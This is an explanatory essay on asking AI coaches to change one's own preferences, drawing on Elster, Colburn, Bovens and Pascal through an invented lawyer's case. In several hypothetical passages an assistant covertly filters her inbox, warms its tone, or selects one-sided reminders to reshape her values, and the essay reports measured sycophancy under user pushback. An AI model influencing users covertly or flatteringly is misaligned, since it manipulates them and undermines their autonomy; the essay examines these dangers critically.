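# Using AI Coaching to Change Your Own Preferences: Self-Binding, Consent and Authenticity

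## What does it mean to ask an AI to change what you want?

AI coaching means using a conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for help changing how one lives. Usually the person knows what they want and asks for help getting it, such as a running plan, a budget or a way to stop reading email in bed. But a person can also ask for help changing what they want, and can tell the system to hold them to the change later, when they may have lost interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Google, lists choosing life goals among the things people might bring to an AI assistant, and suggests that assistants could end up influencing who people want to become.

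Maya, an invented lawyer, has an AI assistant that can see her calendar and work email. She asks it to get her home by seven each evening and to help her care less about promotion. She also tells it to refuse if she later asks to be released. That instruction makes the arrangement a Ulysses contract, an agreement that others will hold a person to an earlier decision even if the person later tries to cancel it. The name comes from the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

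### Getting home by seven, and caring less

Maya's first request is for habit coaching, which helps a person act on values they already hold. She already thinks evenings at home matter, but she doesn't follow through because her six o'clock call runs long and she keeps answering emails. The assistant can block her calendar, draft the handover note and warn her at half past six. In June she can count the evenings she spent at home, and she will judge the total by the same standard she had in January.

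"Help me care less about promotion" can mean two things. Maya may have already decided that promotion isn't worth what she gives up for it but still crave it, as people can crave cigarettes after deciding to quit. Helping her bring her feelings into line with that judgment is similar to helping her leave work on time. The harder reading, and the one meant here, is that she still thinks promotion is worth caring about, since it would bring recognition and a say in which cases the firm takes. But she sees that she keeps putting this value ahead of the other one, and she would rather become someone for whom it matters less. She is then asking for value coaching, or help changing her values.

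Maya would find it hard to judge whether the coaching was good for her. Suppose it works, and a friend asks her about it in June. Promotion no longer matters much to her, so she says it was good. Now suppose that in January she had instead asked to care less about evenings at home, and that this coaching had worked equally well. In June she would have approved of that change too. Since she would have approved of either change, her approval is poor evidence about which was better. Judging by what she cared about in January doesn't settle the question either, because by that standard she has lost an ambition worth having, even though she asked to lose it. Philosophers often call Maya before and after the change her earlier and later selves, which need not imply that she is two people.

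The difficulty is limited because coaching that changes one value leaves most of the others in place. In June, Maya can still ask whether she is honest with clients, whether she sleeps, and whether her friends find her better company, as she would have in January. The question gets harder the more of her outlook depends on the value she is changing. For a lawyer, ambition may be closely tied to pride in the work and to much else.

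Habit coaching can also change values, so the distinction between habit and value coaching classifies requests better than outcomes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new field to study how AI systems change what people want, and proposed a simple causal model for it. In their model, preference shapes behavior, but behavior also shapes preference, and often comes first. Practice builds skill, and people on average prefer activities they find easier. Six months of leaving at half past six might therefore produce part of the change Maya asked for in her second request, without anyone intending it.

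### Wanting to want

A preference, in the ordinary sense, is a ranking of one thing above another that shows in what a person wants or chooses. Franklin and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any conscious or automatic mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Economists tend to infer preferences from choices, while philosophers more often ask people what they prefer. The two methods give opposite answers for Maya, because her calendar shows her choosing the office over dinner, but she says she prefers dinner.

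An assistant with only Maya's calendar could not tell which of these is right. Her late nights are equally consistent with preferring to work and with preferring to be at home but repeatedly failing to leave. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rationally that person pursues them from observation without adding a normative assumption. So the assistant can't learn from the data whether Maya needs habit coaching or value coaching. She has to say, and deciding to trust what she says over what she does is itself a normative assumption.

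A value is something a person judges worth caring about, and it guides many preferences. Because Maya cares about promotion, she takes the weekend brief over the hike, the partners' dinner over her sister's birthday, and the visible case over the interesting one. An assistant that talked her out of one of those choices would change one preference, but if it made her value promotion less, all of those preferences would shift, along with others that nobody had thought about in January.

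People also have preferences about their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires, and the more recent term is meta-preferences. For example, someone may notice a racist instinct in himself and want not to have it. Maya's second request expresses a meta-preference, since she wants to want promotion less.

Franklin and colleagues warn against letting a meta-preference win automatically, even if it seems the more considered view. A weak meta-preference, they say, should not simply override a strongly held first-order one. They also question the common practice of defining what a person "really" wants as what she would prefer with full information, calm reflection and no pressure. They argue that those conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional and dynamic parts of their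 lives. Maya made her request in a quiet week in January. The night before a trial, with the case finally coming together, she might say that this is when she is most herself. The structure of her preferences doesn't show whether her calm or excited state better represents what she wants.

### Minding how the change comes about

A person can welcome a new preference and still object to how she got it. Suppose the assistant talks with Maya every Friday about what the week's work was for, brings up her own reasons on both sides, and lets her argue back. Or suppose it hides news of colleagues' promotions from her inbox and warms its tone whenever she leaves early, without telling her. Maya might end up with the same preferences by June either way, but she could be grateful for the Friday talks and furious to discover what the assistant had done in secret.

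Franklin and colleagues call an attitude like hers a preference-change preference, a view about which ways of forming preferences are acceptable, regardless of which preferences result. They cite several attempts to write such views down. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behavior in harmful ways. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to influences that work without a person's knowledge, because the person then cannot correctly understand why she has the preference. His objection applies to the hidden inbox filter but not to the Friday conversations.

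Libertarian paternalism, the doctrine of Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, also fits Maya's case badly. It holds that influence is acceptable when it avoids coercion and material incentives and helps people toward their own goals without changing those goals. Habit coaching easily meets this standard, but value coaching doesn't, even though Maya asked for it, because it changes a goal. Thaler and Sunstein were probably thinking of governments and employers who arrange other people's choices uninvited, so their rule offers little guidance for someone who asks to be influenced.

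Her invitation involves both autonomy and authenticity. Autonomy is making one's own decisions and acting on them. Authenticity concerns whether the preferences and values behind those decisions are the person's own. Many philosophers make authenticity a condition of full autonomy, yet a person can control a decision without owning the values behind it, and vice versa. If Maya begs for release in March and the assistant keeps her work account locked, her love of evenings at home may be entirely her own even though she is not in control of that evening. She might also plan her career with complete freedom around an ambition that ten years at the firm instilled in her without her noticing. Her January request looks like an exercise of autonomy, but that does not obviously settle whether the resulting values will be authentic.

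### How far people already do this

Usage studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly count personal guidance, which is broader than self-change, and they disagree widely about how common such guidance is. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) used a language model to classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up roughly 29% of messages, but that category includes school tutoring and general how-to advice alongside health, fitness and self-care. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. ChatGPT's consumer users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be some 50 million a day. Maya's first request would probably have counted as practical guidance and her second as personal reflection.

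A ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders from the same year gave a very different impression. According to the summary in *Brainrot* (2026), its top three uses of generative AI were, in order, therapy and companionship, organizing one's life, and finding purpose. Chatterji and colleagues think his sample is unrepresentative because he gathered it by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. They are probably right that it doesn't show how common each use is, since few people write a post about having a cover letter fixed. The ranking is better evidence that some people bring questions of purpose to a chatbot and find it worth telling others.

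Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and 30% used chatbots for diet and fitness information, which is closer to habit coaching. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a later survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, which found that 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at some point.

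Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of what people ask AI for advice about. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that about 38,000 of these, or 6%, sought personal guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, and relationships and personal finance together for 23%. The other five topics, including personal development, made up less than a quarter. The researchers counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do, such as "Should I…?", so a request like "help me care less about promotion" might not have been counted.

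In the same data, Claude's replies were sycophantic (too ready to agree) in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back, against 9% where they did not. A coach with that weakness might give in as soon as Maya argued, even though she had told it to refuse. Anthropic measured lower rates in its newer models, but that test covered relationship and other personal advice, and no user in it had asked the model to hold firm against them.

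The highest estimate of use comes from an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times reported on at the end of November 2026. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations asked for life advice, and nearly half of those concerned conflicts with other people. Such conflicts therefore made up about 7% of all conversations, more than three times the 2025 figure for relationships and personal reflection. Usage may have grown, but the two counts probably also defined their categories differently, since help with wording a message to an ex could count as writing in one and life advice in the other. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper the document. OpenAI has not published it, and Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) adds that the figures do not show how many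 different people ask, how often, or whether they act on the answers.

Counts of advice-seeking still don't capture cases like Maya's. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts, comes closest. Some of the people posting had deliberately set up a chatbot to structure their behavior and reinforce their own goals. Such posts can show that people do this, but not how often. Whether it works is a separate question, and Anthropic's researchers say they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

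### What Maya's request leaves to settle

Another lawyer, passed over for promotion, might decide that she never wanted it. The social theorist Jon Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately shaping one's own desires, and we would need to show that Maya is doing the second. Even if she is, it is unclear whether anyone can acquire a preference by deciding to, or whether AI coaches and commitment contracts produce the changes people want.

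If they do, her instruction to refuse becomes serious. When may Maya in January bind Maya in June? Does her consent in January make the values she holds in June her own? If the two disagree along the way, which should the coach serve? These questions assume that the January request was her own. But the assistant might have given her the idea over months of conversation about how tired she sounded, and it would then have helped produce the permission that empowers it. The answers to all of these questions determine which rules and safeguards could make her permission sound, and how much even a sound permission would settle.

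## How does planning your character differ from being adapted by circumstance?

Suppose Maya made no request in January. In March the partners at her law firm vote not to promote her, and the next morning she asks her assistant to help her care less about promotion. A friend might think of the fox in Aesop's fable, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and walks off saying they were sour anyway.

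*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) distinguishes two ways a person can come to want roughly what is available. In adaptive preference formation, her desires shift, without her noticing, to fit what she thinks she can have, as when the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In character planning, she deliberately works on her own desires, perhaps because of the same limits. Elster held that adaptive preference formation undermines autonomy and that character planning does not, or at least not for the same reason. Philosophers have argued since then about how to justify that view, and some doubt it.

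### The fox would still be better off with the grapes

In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton attributes the fox's change to a blind causal mechanism, a drive that operates "behind his back". A Stoic or a Buddhist who can't have grapes may also stop wanting them, but she does so by training herself, because she wants her desires to fit the world. Holton sees nothing irrational in changing one's desires this way.

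Elster cared about the difference because of a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Suppose someone fences off the vineyard. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so by his own wants he has lost nothing. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), Elster answers that the fox thinks them sour only because he was convinced he would never get them, and that a preference with this history can hardly justify keeping him out. Holton adds that if desires adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and these utilitarians would have no way to choose between policies. He also thinks the fox would clearly have been better off if we had given him the grapes, however well he copes without them.

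Maya's contentment by June is a poor defense of her partners' vote if the vote produced that contentment. Her partners could still use the utilitarian's argument to claim that the vote did her no harm, and an assistant that coaxed her into contentment would have made that defense easier to offer.

Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, compares several versions of the fable, which differ in what the fox changes. In a nineteenth-century English version he declares that he has no taste for grapes, in Phaedrus's Latin he believes that these grapes are unripe, and in La Fontaine's French he calls them good only for low-lives. Maya could likewise lose her taste for partnership, come to believe that partners earn less than they do, or start to see ambition as vulgar. Bovens calls the last of these a shift of frame and thinks it need not involve self-deception. A smoker who finds the shop shut and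 reminds himself that cigarettes are unhealthy is telling himself something true that he already knew. Maya's new complaints about partnership may be true too, since partners do work late, so checking their accuracy won't tell us whether she resembles the fox.

Elster suggested some signs an observer could use to distinguish character planning from adaptation to circumstance. People who adapt tend to overshoot, turning against what they can't have more than their situation requires, while planners can fit their wants exactly to what is possible. Adapters also usually devalue what they can't have, while planners place more value on what they can. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that the two processes often mix. A soldier who hopes combat will make him brave may ask for a posting to the front, deliberately exposing himself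 to an unplanned process. If he comes back indifferent to danger, that overshooting is evidence neither for nor against Elster's claim.

Mongin also doubts that ordinary utility theory, in which only comparisons between the numbers are meaningful, can distinguish coming to value one option more from coming to value another less. Suppose Maya's evenings at home score 6 and promotion scores 8. If evenings rise to 9, or if promotion instead falls to 5, evenings come out one point ahead, and with no absolute zero the two results represent the same preference. A third item can separate them if its own value hasn't changed. A weekend hike worth 7 ranks below both of the others in the first case and above both in the second. Maya could roughly test this by asking whether she has come to enjoy her evenings more or whether her work merely appeals to her less compared with everything else.

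Signs like these matter more because Elster has no account of exactly what the fox loses. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) describes Elster's attempts to find one. Elster says autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief. He considers several definitions of autonomous desires, such as those a person has deliberately chosen or acquired, but rejects them all. He settles for autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever desires remain once we remove those that faulty mechanisms produced. Colburn objects that this is circular. Elster says the fox's mechanism is faulty because it undermines autonomy, but then defines autonomy by the absence of such mechanisms.

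Elster also offered some partial tests. One lets us presume that a person's wants are autonomous if she would most like something she can't have, since her wants then haven't simply adjusted to what is available. Maya would meet it if she planned a life without partnership and still admitted that she would love to be a partner. Another test rules out certain reversals in how a person ranks her options. Mongin found that the two tests conflict in one of Elster's central examples, the way the Industrial Revolution changed what people wanted.

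### Causes, awareness and wants about wants

Colburn finds three accounts of the distinction in Elster's text and thinks none of them works. In one passage, Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, whereas planners use conscious strategies to change their desires. Taken literally, this can't be the difference, because deliberate changes have causes too. If Maya reads the Stoics for six months and becomes less ambitious as a result, the reading caused the change. To keep this distinction, Elster would have to claim that planners escape physical causation, and he never argues for that.

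The fox doesn't know what is happening to him, but that alone doesn't make his preference less autonomous. People form most of their preferences without knowing how, and nobody decides to want lunch or sleep. If lack of awareness were enough to undermine autonomy, nearly all eating and sleeping would be suspect.

Elster also writes that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn discusses this idea the most because it fits an influential theory of autonomy. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, building on Frankfurt's second-order desires, defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Maya, who wants to want promotion less, seems to be exercising this capacity.

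Colburn gives two counterexamples, the second more serious. In the first, someone who is always painfully hungry sets out to develop a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. A first-order desire motivates her, yet this is surely character planning. The second comes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants not to have such disobedient wants. On Dworkin's theory, she would become more autonomous by learning to want to wash them. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she trusted her reluctance and questioned her wish to be obedient, and Colburn agrees.

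The case counts against Elster as well as Dworkin. The wife's wish to be obedient may itself be sour grapes, if she formed it because her society had so little to offer an independent-minded woman. Yet if character planning just means that higher-order desires reshape lower ones, her growing fondness for dishes counts as planning even if it happens unconsciously. Colburn also asks why a desire should have authority over others merely because it is about them.

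Maya's wish to mind less might have a similar source. If the firm has spent ten years teaching its lawyers that a good colleague doesn't resent a vote, her wish is partly a result of that teaching. The resentment she is asking the assistant to help her lose may then be a better guide to what she thinks of the decision.

### Influences that don't survive being known

Colburn replaces Elster's residue with a positive definition. A person is autonomous, he proposes, when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives in accordance with that decision. She decides for herself to the extent that she meets two conditions:

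- **Endorsement.** She has a disposition such that, if she reflected on what she ought to pursue in her life, she would judge some such things valuable.
- **Independence.** Her reflection is free, or would be free if it took place, from factors that limit how far we can say that she is deciding for herself.

Endorsement requires only a disposition, not actual reflection, so people who rarely reflect can still be autonomous. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who ends up working on a cure for cancer without ever having weighed the two careers. She has endorsed her choice if she knew her alternatives and could have told us why she chose as she did.

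Colburn admits that independence is vague. Dworkin had listed influences that subvert a person's reflection, including hypnotic suggestion and subliminal messages, and had asked for a principle that would unite them. Colburn proposes covert influence, which a person is under when the explanation for one of her commitments is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. He holds that independence requires freedom from covert influence, but leaves open whether that freedom is sufficient.

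He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval people in the audience want ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is good, but they want it because of the frames. If the manager told them about the frames, some would find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, and others would disown the desire and feel it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames would no longer explain a preference that the person sincerely holds.

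In a more everyday example from Crisp, an advertiser links a brand of cosmetics with the buyer's unconscious wish for adventure. Nobody would buy it, he suggests, if the advertisement openly told people with a sense of adventure to use this brand. His example suggests that we can roughly test for covert influence by stating the mechanism openly and seeing whether it still works. Many influences that people happen not to notice would still work. Maya may not realize that she likes being home by seven partly because the trains are empty at half past six, but if someone pointed it out, she would agree and go on liking it.

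The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he admitted to himself that he thought so only because they were out of reach. A planner can admit that she is trying to want grapes less because they are out of reach, and keep trying. Colburn concludes that adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is. He grants that this defence of Elster works only for readers who accept his own account of autonomy, for which he gives little direct argument.

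### Other places to draw the line

*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarizes it, someone like the fox changes his ranking of particular things without reasoning about what makes things of that kind desirable, whereas a planner can revise her reasons as well. Maya would fail this test if she scorned partnership at her own firm but envied a friend who had become a partner at another. Colburn agrees with the philosopher David Zimmerman that Bovens looks at the content of preferences when the problem lies elsewhere, and so ignores important kinds of adaptation. A more thorough fox would give up plums along with grapes and revise his whole view of fruit. Maya might similarly lose all respect for titles, influence and recognition, at any firm, because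 of one vote, and her preferences would still be coherent.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), an article that builds on Bovens, gives a partial answer. Someone might prefer a fuel-efficient car to a more elegant one because she has a long commute. If she can't get the efficient car, her commute is still as long, so she has no new reason to think efficiency matters less, though she may need to change her plans. Similarly, the vote doesn't change Maya's reasons for wanting a say in which cases the firm takes, but it does give her a reason to stop spending her weekends trying to win one. A coach could help her stop without persuading her that the say was never worth having.

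The same article reports a more radical challenge from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who argues that when an adaptive preference troubles us, something other than the adaptation explains why. If the partners had passed Maya over because she is a woman, for instance, the discrimination might explain most of our unease about her contentment in June. That seems right about some cases. But even after a fair vote, we may still wonder whether she has thought about what she wants or merely reacted to the disappointment.

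Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, is more troubled by people who know what they are doing. We usually hold someone responsible for acting on preferences that she built up herself, but not for acting on preferences that other people induced in her by conditioning or hypnosis. He points out that this is not the same as the distinction between preferences caused by oneself and preferences caused by others. The fox changed his own preferences, and so does a person who deliberately resigns herself to oppression by extinguishing the desires that it frustrates, which Zimmerman calls self-abnegation. Colburn's account of the fox depends on the process being covert, so it doesn't rule out self-abnegation, which can be done openly. Colburn adds only that planning can support autonomy where the person would, on reflection, approve of the character she is aiming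 at, and that even then it need not.

Zimmerman suggests that in character building a person's values guide the change, while in the bad cases she adjusts her preferences to whatever is feasible. He concedes that the contrast remains unclear. The wife in Friedman's example shows one reason, because obedience is now one of her own values. To discount it because of how she acquired it, we would need a separate account of which values are really hers.

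The philosopher Donald Bruckner cares less about where a preference came from than about whether the person could retain it autonomously. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes his test, which is that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. Breakey's example of Amy makes this view attractive. Her parents forced her to practice tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune from her talent. Now she is grown and free of them, and she loves the game and would feel real loss if anyone stopped her from playing.

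Bruckner's test is weakest when coaching is most effective, because Maya in June would approve of whichever change the coaching had produced. Amy's endorsement is more convincing because the people who shaped her no longer influence her, so she can compare tennis with other things without their help. An assistant that talks to Maya every day is still influencing her, and we would trust her endorsement more if she had spent some weeks without the assistant.

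### The morning after the vote

Maya's request could lead to two different conversations. In one, she tells the assistant that the partners turned her down, that her next chance is two years off, and that she can't feel like this until then. It asks what she had hoped promotion would bring. She says recognition, and a say in which cases the firm takes. They work out that she could get some of the recognition by teaching a course, but that for now she will have to do without a say in the cases. She still thinks partnership is worth having, but over the spring she thinks about it less.

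In the other conversation, she asks, "Partnership is a trap anyway, isn't it?" The assistant agrees and describes the hours, the divorces and the capital that new partners have to put in. It is all true, and she feels better. She raises the subject again the following week, and by June she is sure she never wanted to be a partner. This kind of conversation happens easily with a system that is too ready to agree, a weakness Anthropic found in some of Claude's advice.

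The vote prompted both conversations, so being prompted by circumstance can't be what separates them. Colburn's test separates them better, by whether Maya can acknowledge the cause of the change and still go on with it. In the first conversation she can say, "I'm trying to want this less because they didn't give it to me," and carry on as before. In the second she can't say, "I think it's worthless because they didn't give it to me," without noticing that this is no reason to think it worthless. An assistant could ask her early on whether, in February, she thought partnership was a trap.

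It could also ask what she would do if the managing partner rang tomorrow to offer her the partnership after all. Breakey describes a kind of adaptation in which a person works up scorn for something she can't have and habitually thinks only about its defects. If it suddenly becomes available, she easily drops the scorn and admits that she wanted it all along. If Maya calls partnership a trap but would accept it right away, she is probably in this state. If she says she would refuse, we learn less, because people are bad at predicting how they would respond to offers nobody has made, and because a thoroughly adapted person might refuse as well.

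Breakey would judge Maya less harshly than Elster does. He distinguishes scorn, and the fox's false belief about the grapes, from what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. In Hellenistic adaptation, a person drops a desire because it makes her unhappy and she is unlikely to satisfy it. She needn't think less of the object. Breakey defends the change even when it is largely unconscious, since it spares her disappointment, anxiety and a hopeless pursuit. He also doubts that deliberate planning and blind adaptation are as distinct as Elster supposes. People who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up are consciously trying to change what they want, though they are far from following a Stoic regimen. Maya's message to her assistant the morning after the vote falls somewhere between planning and adaptation.

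Bovens has the more practical worry that a person can become so skilled at coping that she loses the courage to change her situation, like an underpaid worker who develops simple tastes when he ought to ask for a raise. He thinks adjusting one's tastes and frames is often the best response when nothing can be changed. So it matters whether Maya's vote is final. If the firm has an appeal procedure, or the partners broke their own rules, even the honest first conversation may do her a disservice by starting with her feelings. An assistant that can see her work email might know about the procedure before she does.

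### Argument, practice, praise and reminders

Philosophers devised these tests for cases like the fox and the housewife, but we can also use them to compare the methods a coach might use. Open argument does best. Suppose the assistant suggests to Maya that she liked her work more when she wasn't counting votes, and she thinks it over and agrees. Her explanation of her new attitude then matches the one an outsider would give, which Colburn regards as the normal case. If someone takes up the harp because he thinks playing well is valuable, others will usually explain his choice the same way, whereas nobody explains a brainwashed convert's faith by repeating his account of seeing the light. Argument also changes Maya's reasons along with her preference rankings, as Bovens requires, and she is likely to endorse the result. Zimmerman's question remains, since the assistant can argue from her own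 values or merely from the fact that the partners have said no.

Scheduled practice is harder to classify. Maya leaves at half past six every day, cooks, and after some months enjoys it. Much of this happens without her noticing, so a simple test of awareness would count it as adaptation. Yet she can know that repetition breeds fondness and enjoy the cooking just as much, which makes it harmless by Colburn's standard. Zimmerman would ask whether she chose the routine because she values her evenings or because the office has nothing left to offer her. Bovens notes that people who acquire a taste by exposure often find no new reasons for it, so her evenings may improve without changing her view of promotion.

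Practice can also work in a less innocent way. Bovens retells an experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith, who had people do a very boring task and then tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who were paid little to say this were more likely than the well-paid to report afterwards that they had enjoyed the task. Bovens's explanation is that the well-paid could attribute what they said to the money, while the others needed another reason and decided that they must have meant it. Suppose the assistant has Maya post cheerful messages about life after ambition, and she comes to believe them in this way. She would probably stop believing them if she learned how the belief arose. Writing the posts therefore seems covert in a way that cooking dinner does not, though both are practice.

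Whether praise helps Maya plan her character or adapts her to circumstance depends on what she takes it to mean. If she sets up a congratulatory message for every early departure, knows that it is automatic, and finds it cheering anyway, she can fully explain its effect. She can't fully explain it if the assistant's tone becomes warmer whenever she leaves early and she mistakes this for a considered opinion of how she is living. Elster's contrast between drives and meta-preferences doesn't separate these cases, since both start from the same wish to want promotion less. Praise can also undermine that wish after the vote, because an assistant that compliments Maya on no longer caring about promotion is giving her recognition for no longer wanting recognition. By Bovens's standard her preferences would then be muddled, though she might happily endorse them for as long as the compliments continued.

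Selective reminders come closest to Breakey's description of scorn. Every Friday the assistant brings up a missed dinner or a partner's ruined holiday, but never the case that Maya would have loved to run. If she doesn't know that the assistant is selecting what to mention, the influence is probably covert, because she would ask what it had left out if she knew. Her endorsement would also count for little, since she would be reflecting on an edited record. If she asked for the one-sided list, as a smoker might pin up a photograph of a diseased lung, she knows what is missing and can supply it herself. Even then, the list may leave her with far more contempt for partnership than she needed in order to sleep.

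She might also ask for the change without wanting to know how the assistant brings it about. In a footnote, Colburn considers a similar case, in which someone who has failed to change his preferences by open means asks an expert in covert methods to change them. Colburn says that the means can be covert even if the decision to use them is not, but he doesn't reconcile this with his claim that covert influence destroys independence. In June, Maya would know that she had asked to care less, but she would be wrong about what had made her care less, and would probably think she had seen through the partners. Whether her request makes up for that mistake depends on how far a value's history decides whose value it is. Historical theories of authenticity centre on the claim that it does.

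## Can you acquire a preference on purpose?

When Maya asks her assistant to help her care less about promotion, she assumes she can do so by trying. Some states of mind can't be reached that way. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake, and a guest who resolves to be spontaneous at dinner isn't being spontaneous, because they are following a plan. Elster's (1983) chapter *States That Are Essentially By-Products* examines states that come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends, because trying to produce them prevents them.

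Elster was partly correcting himself. His earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, had emphasized the idea that people can choose their own character, and in his preface he admits that he had been too enthusiastic about it. His 1981 article *States that are Essentially by-products* calls attempts to will such states an "excess of will", and he suspects that they are becoming more common. An AI assistant probably makes such attempts more tempting, since typing "help me relax about work" is as easy as typing "book me a train".

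### Which preferences slip away

Elster's definition became milder over time. In 1983 he wrote that nobody can bring these states about intentionally. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), he says that a person can't realize them by actions motivated *only* by the desire to realize them. His examples include forgetting, believing, sleeping, laughing, overcoming a stutter, and desiring, as when someone tries to overcome sexual impotence. If all desires were such states under the 1983 definition, Maya couldn't plan her preferences at all. The milder definition allows her to cook partly because she hopes to grow fond of cooking, as long as she also has other reasons, such as being hungry or expecting her sister.

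In the introduction to Elster's book, Holton distinguishes two reasons why trying can fail. Stendhal wanted to be natural, but he faced a conceptual obstacle that no amount of skill could overcome, because an effort to be natural isn't natural. The insomniac's obstacle is causal, since most of us happen to be unable to fall asleep by trying, but we could have been otherwise. Holton places relaxing and being modest somewhere in between. A clever enough coaching method might get around a causal obstacle but not a conceptual one.

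Maya wants a taste for cooking, which is among the easiest things to acquire on purpose. People announce that they are going to learn to like olives, eat one a day, and often succeed, and knowing what they are trying to do doesn't get in the way. Enjoying a particular evening is harder to bring about deliberately, like falling asleep, because she will enjoy it less if she keeps checking whether she is enjoying it.

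Maya would find it easier to acquire a value than to lose one. Trying to care less about promotion is like trying to forget something. Elster repeats the old observation that nothing fixes an experience in memory like the effort to forget it, and Maya thinks about promotion every time she checks whether she still minds about it.

Maya's reasons can also get in the way. Elster says that a person who throws himself into a political cause may find that he has acquired a character, while one who joins solely to build his character will fail or succeed only by accident. The same applies to Maya if she has dinner with her sister solely to become someone who values family, and her sister would probably notice. She can still hope that the dinners will change her, as long as she also has some interest in her sister.

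Elster's 1981 article also counts sincerity and authenticity as by-products, and notes that both words sound faintly ridiculous when people apply them to themselves. So Maya would gain little by asking the assistant to make her values more authentic.

By-products also make results hard to interpret. If Maya cares less about promotion by June, she will be inclined to credit the coaching, even if the reason is that her sister moved nearby in April. Elster calls this the intellectual fallacy of by-products, which means explaining a state as the result of an action designed to produce it, when the state is a sign that no such action was taken.

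### Pascal's advice to the would-be believer

The classical attempt to get around the problem comes from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argues in his wager that believing in God is the prudent bet. He then imagines a reader who accepts the argument and wants to believe, but can't. Pascal tells him to begin as other believers did, by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. This, Pascal writes, will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness".

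Davis, in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, published in 1991, recalls a student he names Peter, a minister's son who wanted his parents' faith and couldn't talk himself into it. Davis thinks Pascal's advice could work for someone like Peter and states conditions that are together sufficient for it:

- Reason can't settle whether the proposition is true.
- The person strongly desires to believe it.
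- The person understands that believing it is in his interest.
- The person acts as if he believes it.

The first condition limits the claim. Davis could not make himself believe, even for a fortune, that a rhinoceros is hiding in the college gymnasium, because anyone can go and look. Peter can decide to go to Mass, and going may change what he believes over months or years, but Davis does not claim that Peter can believe by deciding to.

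Elster (2003), in *Pascal and decision theory*, argues that acting as if one believes leads to sincere belief only through a process that makes the person forget why he started. The worry is that to believe something is to take it to be true, and someone who remembers that he believes only because believing benefits him has no reason to take it to be true. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a stronger claim about beliefs that a person acquires simply by willing them. As Winters reconstructs it in *Acquiring Beliefs at Will*, nobody who has willed himself to believe something regardless of its truth can afterwards hold the belief while fully aware that he acquired it that way.

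Winters disputes Williams's claim, and there is also good reason to doubt that Peter needs to forget. What supports a belief now can differ from what started it. Peter could remember that he went to Mass in order to believe, and say that what he found there has since convinced him. He needs to forget only if his original motive is still the belief's only support.

Other writers disagree about whether Pascal's convert finds such support. The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that the method works but called it self-deception, because it involves playing tricks on oneself and suppressing one's critical faculties. Davis replies that Pascal recommends it only where reason can't decide, so the convert isn't believing against the evidence. He adds that the convert can't suspend judgment, because declining to wager on God is in effect wagering against. This answers the charge of ignoring the odds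 better than the charge of suppressing one's critical faculties. Davis's own list of useful practices includes never questioning the religion's central claims, which does seem to suppress those faculties.

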